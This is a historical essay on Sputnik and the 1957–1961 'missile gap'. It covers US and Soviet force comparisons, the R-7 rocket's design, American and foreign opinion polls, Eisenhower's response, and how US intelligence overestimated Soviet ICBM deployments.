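# Sputnik and the missile gap: how a narrow technical feat changed the perceived balance of power

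## The strategic balance in 1957 and what Sputnik demonstrated

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The Soviet Union and the United States had both promised satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a programme of joint research then under way, and Americans had assumed that their own country would be first. *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a study of Dwight Eisenhower's presidency, describes Sputnik as a polished metal sphere with a radio transmitter and four antennas. It weighed 184 pounds (84 kg), measured 22 inches across and circled the earth every ninety minutes. Most of those who were alarmed worried about the rocket, because if it could put a satellite in orbit, it could presumably carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

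That worry grew into the "missile gap", the mistaken belief, common from about 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union had or would soon have many more intercontinental missiles than the United States. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* traces the belief to a comparison between the American missile force then planned and estimates of the future Soviet force, which the agency now calls reasonable but erroneous. In 1957 neither country had an intercontinental missile ready for war, and existing forces, nearly all of them bombers, favoured the United States by a wide margin.

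### Forces and output

The strategic balance is the comparison of two states' ability to strike each other's homeland with nuclear weapons. America's ability lay mainly with the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's intercontinental and nuclear strike forces from 1946 to 1991 (Moody 1995, *Building a Strategic Air Force*). An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket weapon with a range above 5,500 km. Its engines burn for a few minutes, and the warhead then coasts to its target, mostly above the atmosphere. The strategic balance as defined here excludes the Soviet Union's medium-range missiles, which could reach Western Europe but not the United States.

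Analysts count missile forces in launchers, the pads or sites from which a crew can fire a missile. A missile without a launcher adds little to a country's striking power on the first day of a war.

Before Sputnik, American intelligence agencies already worried about a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used. In a March 1956 estimate, reprinted in CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, they judged that Soviet planners would want to attack with as little warning as possible but with enough strength to destroy or neutralize American nuclear forces. These aims conflict when the attack relies on bombers, because assembling a large force and flying it across the Arctic takes hours and risks detection. The agencies thought the Soviet Union could not count on surprising both the continental United States and American bases overseas. Missiles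 seemed to ease that constraint because they could cross the same distance in about half an hour, which is much of why a lead in rockets looked so dangerous.

Rockets were only one component of a state's aggregate power, which also includes its output, industry, people, forces and other weapons. In a televised address on 7 November 1957, Eisenhower granted that the Soviets were "quite likely ahead" in satellites, but said that the overall military strength of the free world was distinctly greater than that of the communist countries.

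The available figures support Eisenhower. The standard counts of bombers and launchers come from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group with a long-running project on nuclear arsenals. They appear in Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989* (1990) and a later revision, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996* (1997). The figures for the total American warhead stockpile come from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of historical statistics. Those for the Soviet stockpile come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition.

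Economic output is harder to compare, because the result depends on which country's prices one uses. Greenslade, in *Rubles Versus Dollars*, cites the economist Morris Bornstein's calculation that Soviet gross national product in 1955 was 53% of the American figure in dollar prices and 27% in ruble prices, with a geometric mean of 38%. An economy tends to look bigger at the other country's prices because it produces relatively little of what is expensive at home. For 1964, CIA (1966) put Soviet output at "considerably less than half" of American. The two comparisons fall on either side of the missile-gap years.

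| | United States, 1957 | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1961 | Soviet Union, 1961 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic output (United States = 100) | 100 | 38 (figure for 1955) | 100 | well under 50 (figure for 1964) | Greenslade for 1955; CIA for 1964 |
| Long-range bombers | 1,605 | 28 or 53 | 1,395 | 120 or 133 | Norris and Cochran, 1990; higher Soviet figures from Norris and Cochran, 1997 |
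| Heavy bombers only | 345 | 28 or 53 | 500 | 120 or 133 | As above |
| Nuclear warheads of all kinds | 6,444 | 660 | 24,156 | 2,471 | Gartner for the United States; CNDP for the Soviet Union |
| Warheads carried by long-range forces | 2,460 | 102 or 152 | 3,153 | 423 or 449 | Norris and Cochran, 1990; higher Soviet figures from Norris and Cochran, 1997 |
| ICBM launchers | 0 | 0 | 57 | 10 | Norris and Cochran, 1990 |

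The bomber and launcher figures are for the end of each year, and every Soviet number is an outside estimate. Norris and Cochran relied mostly on US government documents and warned that the agencies that produced them often disagreed. Their count of Soviet bombers for 1957 nearly doubled between the 1990 paper and the 1997 revision, entirely because they raised their estimate of Tu-95 Bears from 5 to 30. The error is proportionally large but hardly affects the comparison.

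A more serious objection is that the American bomber total overstates American strength. In 1957 it included 1,260 B-47s, medium bombers that needed tankers or overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets. The heavy bomber row excludes them and still shows an American lead of at least six to one in 1957 and nearly four to one in 1961. The table also omits the Soviet medium bombers, the Tu-4 and the Tu-16, which according to CIA historians could just reach targets in North America on suicidal one-way missions. The Soviet jet heavy bomber, the M-4 Bison, was never satisfactory, and the Soviet Union built fewer than a hundred.

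The Soviet position did improve in some respects. Between 1957 and 1961 the American lead in warheads carried by long-range forces fell from at least sixteen to one to about seven to one, though the absolute gap grew by several hundred. The ratio of total stockpiles was almost ten to one in both years, but it rose above fourteen to one in 1959. The National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) found that the United States led in numbers of weapons by six to ten years during the build-up. The table's sources are consistent with this, since the Soviet stockpile in 1957 was about the size of the American one in 1951.

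The Soviet Union reached orbit first with an economy perhaps two-fifths the size of the United States' and a tenth as many warheads. A state that cannot match its rival overall can still lead in one area if it starts early and concentrates its resources, and the Soviet government had started early on a very large rocket.

### The R-7 as a rocket

The rocket was the R-7, designed by Sergei Korolev's bureau. Work began in 1953 on a missile required to carry a 3-tonne warhead 8,500 km. Late that year the planners raised the warhead's weight to between 5.5 and 6 tonnes to make room for a thermonuclear bomb, and the design grew to match. The finished missile weighed 280 tonnes at launch. It had a central core with four boosters strapped around it. All five sets of engines lit on the ground, so the designers did not have to start a large engine in flight. Together they produced about 407 tonnes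 (900,000 pounds) of thrust at sea level.

That power was partly a result of Soviet technical weakness. *Eisenhower for Our Time* points out that Soviet engineers could not yet miniaturize their instruments or make lightweight alloys, so they needed a powerful rocket to lift their hardware. The book adds that Soviet warheads were still too big for the nose cone. The R-7's design history suggests a slightly different reason for the rocket's size, that Korolev's bureau scaled up the missile until it could carry a very heavy warhead. Either way, Eisenhower and his advisers did not know in October 1957 how closely the rocket's size was connected to the crudeness of its cargo.

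The first R-7 took off on 15 May 1957 and failed when a fuel leak set one booster on fire. Another lost control and broke up 38 seconds into its flight on 12 July. On 21 August an R-7 flew 6,000 km from what is now the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka peninsula on the Pacific. Five days later the Soviet news agency TASS announced the successful test of an ICBM, but did not mention that the dummy warhead had disintegrated in the upper atmosphere. A second missile flew the same distance on 7 September, and its dummy warhead also disintegrated. Four weeks later a modified R-7 carried Sputnik into orbit.

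A missile with that range is most of the way to being a satellite launcher, and a little mechanics shows why. Ignoring the air and the earth's rotation, the lowest speed that will throw a warhead a given distance is

v = v₀ √(2s / (1 + s)),

where v₀ is 7.9 km per second, the speed of a satellite just above the surface, and s is the sine of half the angle that the flight covers as seen from the centre of the earth. A flight of 8,000 km, roughly the R-7's full range, covers 72 degrees. That makes s about 0.59 and v about 6.8 km per second. For a shot halfway round the world s equals 1 and the formula gives orbital speed exactly. An orbit is in this sense the longest possible missile flight.

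The R-7 therefore needed about another kilometre per second, which it could gain by carrying a lighter load. A rocket's final speed depends on the ratio of its mass when full to its mass once the fuel is gone, and the payload is part of that remaining mass. The R-7's warhead weighed between 5.3 and 5.5 tonnes, about 65 times as much as Sputnik. Even Sputnik 2, launched on 3 November 1957 with a dog on board, weighed 1,121 pounds, less than a tenth as much as the warhead.

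### The R-7 as a weapon

Most of the features that made the R-7 a good space rocket were useless or harmful in a missile that had to survive an attack and fire back. Its cluster of core and boosters could not stand on its own base, and a gust of wind might have knocked it over when empty, so engineers hung the rocket in a ring of steel trusses. This required a huge and expensive launch complex, usually somewhere remote. The missile burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews could not fuel it and leave it. Preparing an R-7 for launch took almost twenty hours, and it could stay ready for no more than a day. By contrast, Norris and Cochran define an American bomber on alert as one that could be in the air within about fifteen minutes.

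The launch sites were also too big to hide from American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft. An enemy who knew where the pads were and had most of a day to hit them could expect to destroy the force on the ground. The R-7 would therefore have been useful mainly for striking first, and there were far too few pads for a first strike to succeed.

The Soviet military had planned fifty launch complexes for the R-7 but built only six, one of which was reserved for space launches. The improved R-7A, with a lighter warhead and a range of 12,000 km, came fully into service in September 1960 but used the same kind of pad and the same fuel. Norris and Cochran count four R-7 launchers at the end of 1960 and no other Soviet ICBMs. Of the ten launchers they count a year later, six were for the R-16, a different missile whose propellants could stay in the tanks for days. The R-16 became the first ICBM that the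 Soviet Union deployed in quantity. The R-7's twenty-hour countdown and well-known launch pad were acceptable for space launches, and its descendants are still flying.

### What an orbit proves

A satellite in orbit is hard evidence of its rocket's thrust. Nobody could have faked Sputnik's weight for long, because radio operators and astronomers all over the world could follow it. Eisenhower told reporters that American scientists were "astonished" at how heavy it was, and Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, accepted at a National Security Council meeting on 10 October that Soviet rocketry was better than the United States had believed. By a rough calculation, lifting Sputnik 2 required a rocket with at least 500,000 pounds of thrust, enough to send an ICBM 5,000 miles. Reaching orbit was also evidence that the rocket's staging worked, since the boosters had to burn evenly and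 drop away cleanly, and that its guidance system could hold it on course until the engines stopped.

Reaching orbit, however, requires much less accuracy than hitting a target. If the engines shut down when the rocket is moving 1 metre per second too fast, a warhead on an 8,000 km flight lands about 4 km too far. The same error on Sputnik would have raised the top of its orbit by about 4 km, from 940 to 944, and its signal would have sounded the same from the ground. The R-7's expected miss distance, which an observer could not have worked out from the satellite, was between 2.5 and 5 km. With a warhead of several megatons, that was adequate against a city but poor against anything hardened.

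Sputnik did not show that a warhead could survive re-entry, because nothing in the launch had to return intact. The missile's warhead section had failed in both of the long flights before October 1957. A warhead enters the atmosphere at more than 6 km per second, and it has to shed the heat and still explode at the right moment.

A satellite launch requires only one rocket and one pad, so observers could not infer from Sputnik how many more missiles a Soviet factory could make, how many crews were in training, how long a missile took to prepare or how many launchers would be ready in three years. Whether there was a missile gap depended on these quantities, and American intelligence had to estimate them with very little evidence.

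In an interview that the *New York Times* printed on 9 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that after the satellite "only technically ignorant people can doubt" the Soviet ICBM. He added that the United States could not have an ICBM, since otherwise it would easily have launched a satellite of its own. He was right that the United States did not yet have a working ICBM, but his reasoning was bad, because the country could have put a satellite into orbit first without one. *Eisenhower for Our Time* describes how, in September 1956, the US Army fired a Jupiter-C, a rocket based on the Redstone, a missile much smaller than an ICBM, to an altitude of 682 miles. The officials in charge had warned its designer, Wernher von Braun, not to put a satellite in the nose. Quarles told Eisenhower after Sputnik that the Redstone could have orbited one a year or more earlier. The United States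 was late into orbit largely because the administration had given the satellite to Vanguard, a separate civilian-style project with a new rocket and a lower priority than the missiles. The administration wanted to share the data openly and to keep the work from interfering with the military programmes.

If a rocket as modest as the Jupiter-C could reach orbit, then launching a satellite was weak evidence of an ICBM, and the stronger evidence was Sputnik's weight. Khrushchev was right that the Soviet Union had a rocket of intercontinental range, and the Americans who doubted it were wrong. But the rocket was not yet a usable weapon, and by the time the first R-7 unit went on alert in December 1959, an American Atlas missile had been on alert for six weeks.

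### Timeline, August 1957 to October 1961

- **21 August 1957:** An R-7 flies 6,000 km to Kamchatka. TASS announces an ICBM on 26 August.
- **4 October 1957:** The Soviet Union launches Sputnik 1.
- **3 November 1957:** Sputnik 2 follows, six times as heavy.
- **31 January 1958:** The United States orbits its first satellite, Explorer 1, on a version of von Braun's Jupiter-C.
- **31 October 1959:** The first American ICBM, an Atlas D, goes on alert in California.
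- **15 December 1959:** The first Soviet R-7 unit goes on alert at Plesetsk, in the north-west of the country.
- **1 May 1960:** Soviet air defences shoot down an American U-2, which ends the flights over Soviet territory.
- **August 1960:** Corona, the first American photographic reconnaissance satellite programme, returns its first film.
- **8 November 1960:** John F. Kennedy, who has campaigned on the missile gap, wins the presidential election.
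- **15 November 1960:** The submarine *George Washington* leaves on the first patrol with Polaris nuclear missiles.
- **6 February 1961:** Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, tells reporters at a background briefing that there is no missile gap.
- **21 September 1961:** A new National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed judgement of the American intelligence agencies, sharply cuts the figure for Soviet ICBM launchers.
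- **21 October 1961:** Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, says in a public speech that American nuclear forces are far stronger than Soviet ones.

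## How the launch changed public and elite opinion

Sputnik's weight was good evidence that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket. In the autumn of 1957, many politicians and editors went further, arguing that a country with a satellite must have missiles, that its missiles put it ahead in science, and that a lead in science meant its system was winning. Few made the whole argument at once, and polls suggest that most Americans accepted only the first part.

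### From a satellite to a winning system

Within hours of the launch, Americans were drawing conclusions about Soviet missiles. The head of public affairs at NORAD, the new North American air defence command, spent a whole day answering reporters' calls without official guidance. In *Being Chastised for Speaking Truthfully About Sputnik*, a letter to American Heritage, he recalled arguing that if the Soviets could put something 180 miles over American heads today, "why not on our heads tomorrow?" *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of *Eisenhower for Our Time*, quotes Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator, calling the satellite "more proof of growing Communist superiority in the all-important missile field". The inference from satellites to missiles was the soundest of those drawn from the launch, since the rocket that lifted Sputnik was a missile, though not yet a usable weapon.

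Sputnik was weaker evidence of Soviet strength in science than in missiles. After Sputnik 2, Time magazine wrote in *Knowledge Is Power* (1957) that Russia was determined to surpass the West in science and was "rapidly narrowing the West's shielding lead", which still put the West ahead. The New York Post was gloomier and listed "faulty education, a lack of scientists" among the nation's failings. The historian Walter McDougall, quoted in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears*, thought reporters had missed how far Sputnik was an achievement of engineering rather than science. The difference matters because a government can concentrate money and engineers on one rocket without leading in physics or medicine. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957), Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, complained on 10 October that the United States had made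 great advances in cancer research but that it was hard to get the press interested.

The Soviet announcement in Pravda on 5 October, which Nebraska Studies reprints in English, credited the launch to socialist society. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told the National Security Council that much Soviet comment linked the satellite to the effectiveness of the Communist social system, and he thought it was aimed at underdeveloped countries. The Chinese government quickly declared that the launch proved Soviet military and scientific supremacy.

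American critics said that Americans had gone soft, but rarely that communism worked better. The Post described a nation "more adept at producing washing machines than sputniks". Styles Bridges, a Republican senator, wanted people to worry less about the height of the tailfins on their cars. The playwright Clare Boothe Luce, also a Republican, called the satellite's beeps "an intercontinental outer-space raspberry aimed at American pretensions of superiority". These criticisms were about national character and had little to do with how many missiles either side could fire.

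### American polls

Donald Michael, a social psychologist and physicist, reviewed the early polls at a Washington seminar a year after the launch. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) is the record of that seminar. *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik*, a retrospective article in American Heritage, adds findings on missiles and the fear of war.

| Poll | Subject | Answers | Source |
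|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, Washington and Chicago | Whether Sputnik was a blow to American prestige | 50% yes | International Affairs Seminars of Washington |
| Gallup | Who would make the next great "scientific" advance | 60% the United States | International Affairs Seminars of Washington |
| Gallup | Why the Russians had succeeded | 30% harder work, 20% German scientists, 15% better organization, about 25% no explanation | International Affairs Seminars of Washington |
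| Opinion Research Corporation | Where the United States stood | 13% dangerously behind, 36% behind but would catch up, 46% at least level | International Affairs Seminars of Washington |
| Minneapolis Star and Tribune, Minnesota | Whether the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days | 65% yes | International Affairs Seminars of Washington |
| Gallup, soon after the launch | Who led in "missiles and long-distance rockets" | About 50% the Soviet Union | American Heritage |
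| Early 1958 | Whether Soviet rockets could "wipe out most cities" in a few hours | More than a third yes | American Heritage |

Michael gave no interview dates and mostly paraphrased the questions, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the broad pattern is clear enough. About half of Americans thought the Soviet Union led in missiles, yet most of those Gallup asked expected their own country to make the next big advance. The Opinion Research Corporation's first two groups add up to 49%, close to Gallup's half, and only about a quarter of the people in those two groups called the lag dangerous. Hardly anyone attributed the launch to the merits of the Soviet system, unless "better organization" is counted as one of them.

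This calm rested on little knowledge. Six months before the launch, half the public had never heard of an earth satellite. In a Baltimore survey, 60% had heard of one but only about 17% had a realistic idea of what it was, and Michael reported that these figures hardly changed after Sputnik, despite the many articles about it. In the same city, 54% could not say how the Russians had managed the launch. The Minnesotans who expected an American satellite within a month were wrong by about three months. People seem to have been confident because they were used to being ahead, and probably few had compared the American and Soviet bomber forces.

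Americans appeared more frightened in polls from early 1958. A third or more thought that Soviet rockets could destroy most American cities, and one in three expected a world war by the early 1960s. But pollsters had not asked these questions before, so the answers cannot show how much fear had risen since October. Pollsters did measure Eisenhower's approval rating regularly, and it fell from 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November. Sputnik can explain only part of that drop, because the country was also in a mild recession and Eisenhower had sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce school desegregation.

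### Opinion abroad

Foreign opinion probably moved further than American opinion, but some of the Soviet gain may have been recovery from a fall the year before. The US Information Agency, which ran American publicity overseas, had surveyed Western Europe in late 1956, just after Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising. Its report, which the National Security Archive has published, showed that Soviet standing had fallen, most steeply in Britain.

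Within two weeks of the launch, the U.S. Information Agency had drafted a first assessment, *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957). Its analysts found that Soviet claims of technological superiority had won wide acceptance and that allies worried about a shift in the military balance. They also thought that near-hysteria in the United States was making friendly countries more anxious. A Gallup poll described in The Globalist's *America and Sputnik Losing Face* found that American prestige had fallen in six of seven foreign cities. Enthusiasm for siding with the United States fell within weeks in Germany and France.

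American diplomats disagreed about how much had changed. Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, told the National Security Council that the first reactions were "pretty somber" and that even the best allies needed assurance that the Soviet Union had not overtaken the United States. But Harold Stassen, the president's disarmament adviser, said that delegates at the United Nations were getting over their surprise and had begun to see that each side could still annihilate the other.

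The fullest survey, the U.S. Information Agency's *Impact of US and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (1959), came almost two years later. It contains no percentages, but it concluded that people everywhere tended to equate success in space with military power, and that Sputnik had caused a "revolutionary revision" of Soviet standing. Before 1957, most foreigners had thought the Soviet Union was a long way from challenging American science and industry. American satellites had since restored confidence in American science but not the country's old lead in people's minds, and most now thought the space race was about even.

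Opinion varied by region. West Europeans still thought that American science was better in general but that the Soviet Union was ahead in space, a distinction that many American editors did not make. Greeks took much the same view. Indians apparently considered the Soviet Union the world's scientific leader. The Japanese saw a growing balance between American quality and Soviet quantity. The Turkish press said that the United States had caught up, but most students surveyed at Ankara University thought it was behind in space. The agency suspected that people who depended on American protection were reassuring themselves, which is a problem for any poll of allies.

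Views of overall power may have been slow to change. A CIA memorandum of March 1960 described signs, "by no means conclusive", that opinion abroad was gradually shifting. People had thought the United States was by far the strongest country, but a growing number now felt that the Soviet Union was outstripping it. By then Sputnik was only one of several causes.

### The warning record

The launch surprised the American government much less than it surprised the public. A National Intelligence Estimate of December 1955 judged that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. The next estimate on the subject, in March 1957, moved the date up to 1957. In May, Allen Dulles told Eisenhower that U-2 aircraft had found a second Soviet missile site, at Tyuratam, and CIA analysts thought the activity there might mean a satellite. A report in July quoted a Soviet scientist as saying the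 launch would come in September or October.

The evidence before the launch did not establish a date. Dulles wrote to the Pentagon on 5 July that it was too thin to give even a probable one, and on 30 September, four days before the launch, the CIA circulated a report from a scientific conference suggesting that the satellite was still being tested. Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the agency, later said that by May 1957 her office had a launch window of 20 September to 4 October, but that a colleague refused to circulate it because the information came from the Soviets. She won a case of champagne from him in a bet. The surviving reports with such dates go back only to July, so she may have dated the information two months too early.

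The CIA's own review in 1958 claimed only that the agency had said the Soviet Union could launch a satellite in 1957, not that it had predicted a launch. That warning was still enough for Dulles to tell the National Security Council on 10 October 1957 that the launch had come as no surprise.

Officials had also warned about the effect on opinion. A policy paper that Eisenhower approved in May 1955 predicted considerable prestige for the first country to orbit a satellite, and his adviser Nelson Rockefeller called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower discounted these warnings. He told the council a year later that he had not been "notably enthusiastic" about the satellite programme. The archival introduction to *John Foster Dulles to James C. Hagerty* (1957), a letter from the secretary of state to the president's press secretary, notes that the administration expected the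 launch but was surprised by the public concern.

The CIA had briefed a few senior members of Congress on the satellite, but the other members had no way of knowing that. William Minshall, a Republican congressman from Ohio, accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch".

### Eisenhower in public and in private

In his first public statement, on 5 October, Eisenhower said the launch was of great scientific interest. Four days later he told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". According to NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone*, he also dismissed it as "one small ball in the air". But at the same press conference he conceded that the Soviets had probably gained a psychological advantage, and when asked about American missiles, he said he wished the country were further ahead. Despite these admissions, the reporters were hostile and the next day's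 coverage was poor.

In private, Eisenhower told his cabinet that the United States could still destroy Russia, and secret U-2 photographs gave him reason to think that Soviet missile forces were not far along. He joked to the National Security Council that he was beginning to feel numb on the subject of satellites. He wanted everyone who faced Congress or the press to say that the country had a good plan and would stick to it. When Arthur Larson, who ran the US Information Agency, suggested planning to win the next breakthrough, perhaps by reaching the moon, Eisenhower replied that the country could not outdo the Russians in every field and above all needed a military posture that they would respect.

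Eisenhower was calm about the satellite, but not about everything connected with it. He asked the council whether the lower orbit planned for the American satellite would hurt the country's prestige. Time's *The Race to Come* reported that he ordered an urgent review of the missile programme that same week. His aide Andrew Goodpaster recalled much later that Eisenhower had worried about Soviet long-range missiles for three or four years before Sputnik. Eisenhower could not publish the aerial photographs of the Soviet Union without admitting that American aircraft were violating its airspace. "There are many things that I don't allude to publicly," he wrote to a friend that autumn, adding that some of them would do much to calm people's fears.

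### How far the elites were convinced

Sputnik convinced American elites that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in large rockets, but much less that it had pulled ahead in overall military strength. Even Quarles, who defended the administration's programme, accepted the Soviet lead in rockets. In late November a witness in Washington testified that the United States was still "stronger militarily than Russia", but warned that the Russians were progressing faster and would overtake it, according to a newspaper held by Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. Much of the alarm was a similar forecast about the next few years, which the United States could not refute by pointing to the bombers it had in 1957.

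The division did not follow party lines closely either. By late October, according to another report in Papers Past, many Republicans outside the administration tended to blame the administration, especially after learning of cuts in military research. Sherman Adams, Eisenhower's chief of staff, said the country had no interest in "an outer-space basketball game". Vice President Nixon thought the remark disastrous and said in a speech that it would be a great mistake to brush Sputnik off as a scientific stunt. Larson told the National Security Council that he hesitated to make his own case for a breakthrough because he was not sure he believed it.

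Scientists also disagreed. Several prominent scientists told the New York Times that the United States could have launched first if the government had not held back money. Von Braun begged for permission to try and promised a satellite in sixty days. But Bronk worried that the whole scientific community would start racing to do everything before the Russians. Some of those who called for more spending stood to receive the money, though that does not show they were insincere.

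### Sputnik 2 and Vanguard

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2 on 3 November, which made it harder to dismiss the first launch as a lucky stunt. The official response was also stronger this time. Within days Eisenhower gave the televised address he had avoided in October, and the administration told von Braun to start work on a satellite. When he had offered to build one a month earlier, it had not acted.

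The Navy had planned a dozen Vanguard test flights, with the first serious attempt to reach orbit on the seventh. On 10 October the project's director was still describing the December launch to the National Security Council as a test, but Eisenhower had promised the press a satellite in December. According to American Heritage, after two Sputniks the test rocket and its grapefruit-sized payload came to be seen as the American answer. On 6 December the rocket rose four feet, fell back and exploded on television. The Daily Herald, a British newspaper, ran the headline "Flopnik", and a Soviet delegate at the United Nations asked the Americans whether they would like to apply for technical assistance to backward nations.

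Vanguard was separate from the missile programme, so its explosion was no evidence about the strategic balance. But the failure damaged the belief, which most Minnesotans in the October poll had shared, that the United States could match Sputnik whenever it chose. A *National Intelligence Estimate* reviewing 1957, since published by the U.S. State Department, named the satellite failures alongside Soviet successes as reasons why other countries were examining American power and guarantees more closely. It identified a "significant—though not necessarily a continuing—trend in world power relationships", and most of what it described was a change in how other countries regarded the two powers.

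No poll separates the effects of the three events. The best guess is that Sputnik 1 did most to change views of the Soviet Union, and that Vanguard did more to change views of the United States. In December the press also reported on the Gaither Report, a secret study that warned of a crippling missile attack, so the three events were not the only source of the fears of early 1958.

### How deep the panic went

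Historians disagree about whether Americans panicked. PBS's *Sputnik's Impact on America* opens with Daniel Boorstin's remark that no object so small and harmless had ever created "such consternation". Robert Divine, in *The Sputnik Challenge*, defended Eisenhower's restraint but faulted him for failing to persuade Americans that all was well, which implies that many thought otherwise. Yanek Mieczkowski argues that "the vast majority of Americans did not panic" and that politicians and journalists generated the crisis. McDougall seems to lean the same way, judging by his chapter title, which describes the reaction as "a Media Riot".

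In 1958, Michael had already argued much of what Mieczkowski later argued. He said that if there was any trauma, it was in Washington. The New York Times gave the launch a three-row headline, while the Milwaukee Sentinel put a short article on its third page, and Michael thought the public's reaction was closer to the Sentinel's. A reporter in Sheboygan, Wisconsin, found that people mostly grinned and made a joke. An astronomer who talked to people about the launch gathered that Americans felt they had lost the ball on their own 40-yard line but would still win the game. But the pollster Samuel Lubell thought that people in New Jersey were hiding real misgivings.

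The timing also supports Mieczkowski, though not completely. Symington and the newspapers reacted almost at once, but according to NASA the furor took several days to build while opinion-makers worked out what the launch meant for national security. In the October polls, the public was impressed but not very frightened. By early 1958, after months of speeches, Senate hearings and a televised rocket explosion, a third of the country believed that Soviet missiles could destroy most American cities within hours, although the Soviet Union did not yet have a single operational ICBM launcher. That level of fear was well short of mass hysteria, but too widespread to attribute to a few excitable editors.

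The White House thought the public was more frightened than the early polls suggest. On 7 November Eisenhower told the National Security Council he had heard that day that fear had "pervaded the population". Michael believed that officials in Washington had got this impression from the newspapers, and that their contradictory attempts to reassure people had then confused the public further.

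## How the Soviet missile force was estimated and then counted

By December 1957, American intelligence agencies knew of four launches from the new Soviet test range at Tyuratam, two of which had carried satellites. They nevertheless forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready to fire some time between mid-1960 and mid-1962, but in mid-1961 it had four launchers.

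The forecast appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), where agencies recorded their dissents in footnotes. The estimators started with test firings, then estimated factory capacity, what Soviet leaders probably wanted, and finally the number of missiles on launchers. They had fair evidence about the test firings but very little about the rest, and most of the assumptions they made to fill the gaps raised the total.

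### The figure of 500

In the December estimate, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), the agencies judged that the Soviet Union would probably have up to ten prototype missiles in the hands of trained units between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It could have 100 about a year after that, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. A footnote admitted that both the 10 and the 500 were arbitrary. CIA's *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959), a memorandum on how the forecasts had changed, explains that "in the absence of evidence on Soviet intentions", the agencies had picked 100 and 500 as yardsticks for how fast the Soviet Union could build. But anyone who read "500 by 1961" could easily take it for a prediction.

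The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the number to an earlier scare about bombers. Bird and Bird reprint his account alongside a formerly secret agency history in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap. In 1956 the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. American attachés had counted 28 Bison bombers at a Moscow air show, and Air Force analysts took these for about half the fleet. The analysts used the floor space of the Bison factory to estimate how many more the Soviets could build, assuming two shifts, steadily rising efficiency and a second factory that nobody had seen. American studies also suggested that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers for the attack it was supposedly planning.

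CIA economists noticed in photographs of Soviet bombers that the tail numbers ended in 10 to 14 or 20 to 24, but never in 15 to 19. The factory was apparently building bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten, so output was only about half the estimate. The agencies dropped the bomber forecast after Sputnik. By Kaplan's account, the Air Force then kept the figure of 500 but changed "bombers" to "ICBMs."

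The declassified estimates confirm that the figure of 500 was arbitrary, but they don't confirm Kaplan's account that analysts reused the bomber figure. His account fits the timing, but analysts might also have chosen the same round number twice.

### Test firings

The agencies could count Soviet test flights fairly well, using a radar in Turkey and signals intercepted from the missiles. They also knew that Soviet crews at an older range, Kapustin Yar, had fired at least 300 shorter-range missiles since mid-1953, including 22 in August 1957. With that much practice, the Soviet Union seemed likely to move quickly. Before the 1957 launches, the agencies had expected the first operational ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, according to CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, and afterwards they brought the date forward by about two years. The Joint Staff's intelligence deputy dissented because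 he thought that the two flights before Sputnik had mainly been satellite tests and that the real ICBM test programme had not begun.

The tests then slowed down. In May 1958 the agencies pushed their estimated date for the first ten missiles back to "probably 1959", because they had seen only three more successful long flights since December. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1958) kept this date in August. The agencies still had not changed it by late November, although no Soviet ICBM had flown the full 6,500 km since May. CIA summarized their reasons as the success of the earlier flights, Soviet skill with shorter-range missiles, and a growing suspicion that Soviet engineers had a different approach to testing. The third reason is weak, because the main sign of a different approach was presumably the lack of tests. The agencies did raise their estimate of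 the time needed to go from the first ten missiles to 500, from two years to three, after looking more closely at what it takes to build launch sites and train crews.

In the summer of 1958, Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, noticed that the CIA's count of Soviet ICBM tests didn't fit the forecast. The CIA had counted six tests, but in Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty before it was ready. Lanphier believed the count was too low, rather than the forecast too high. An interagency committee looked for uncounted tests and found none.

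In August 1959 Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, consulted a panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. In November 1958 the panel had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by July, but there had been 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace and was not a crash effort, and the agencies agreed. A 1960 estimate published by the U.S. State Department also describes the test programme as orderly. But the panel still thought that the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962, which was most of the number expected from a crash programme.

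Analysts also assumed that a country which kept testing a missile successfully would deploy it widely. The agency history in Bird and Bird calls this assumption the main flaw in the estimate the agencies approved in February 1960, because Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few R-7s and were waiting for a better missile. The analysts did not know this, and continued testing was their strongest evidence.

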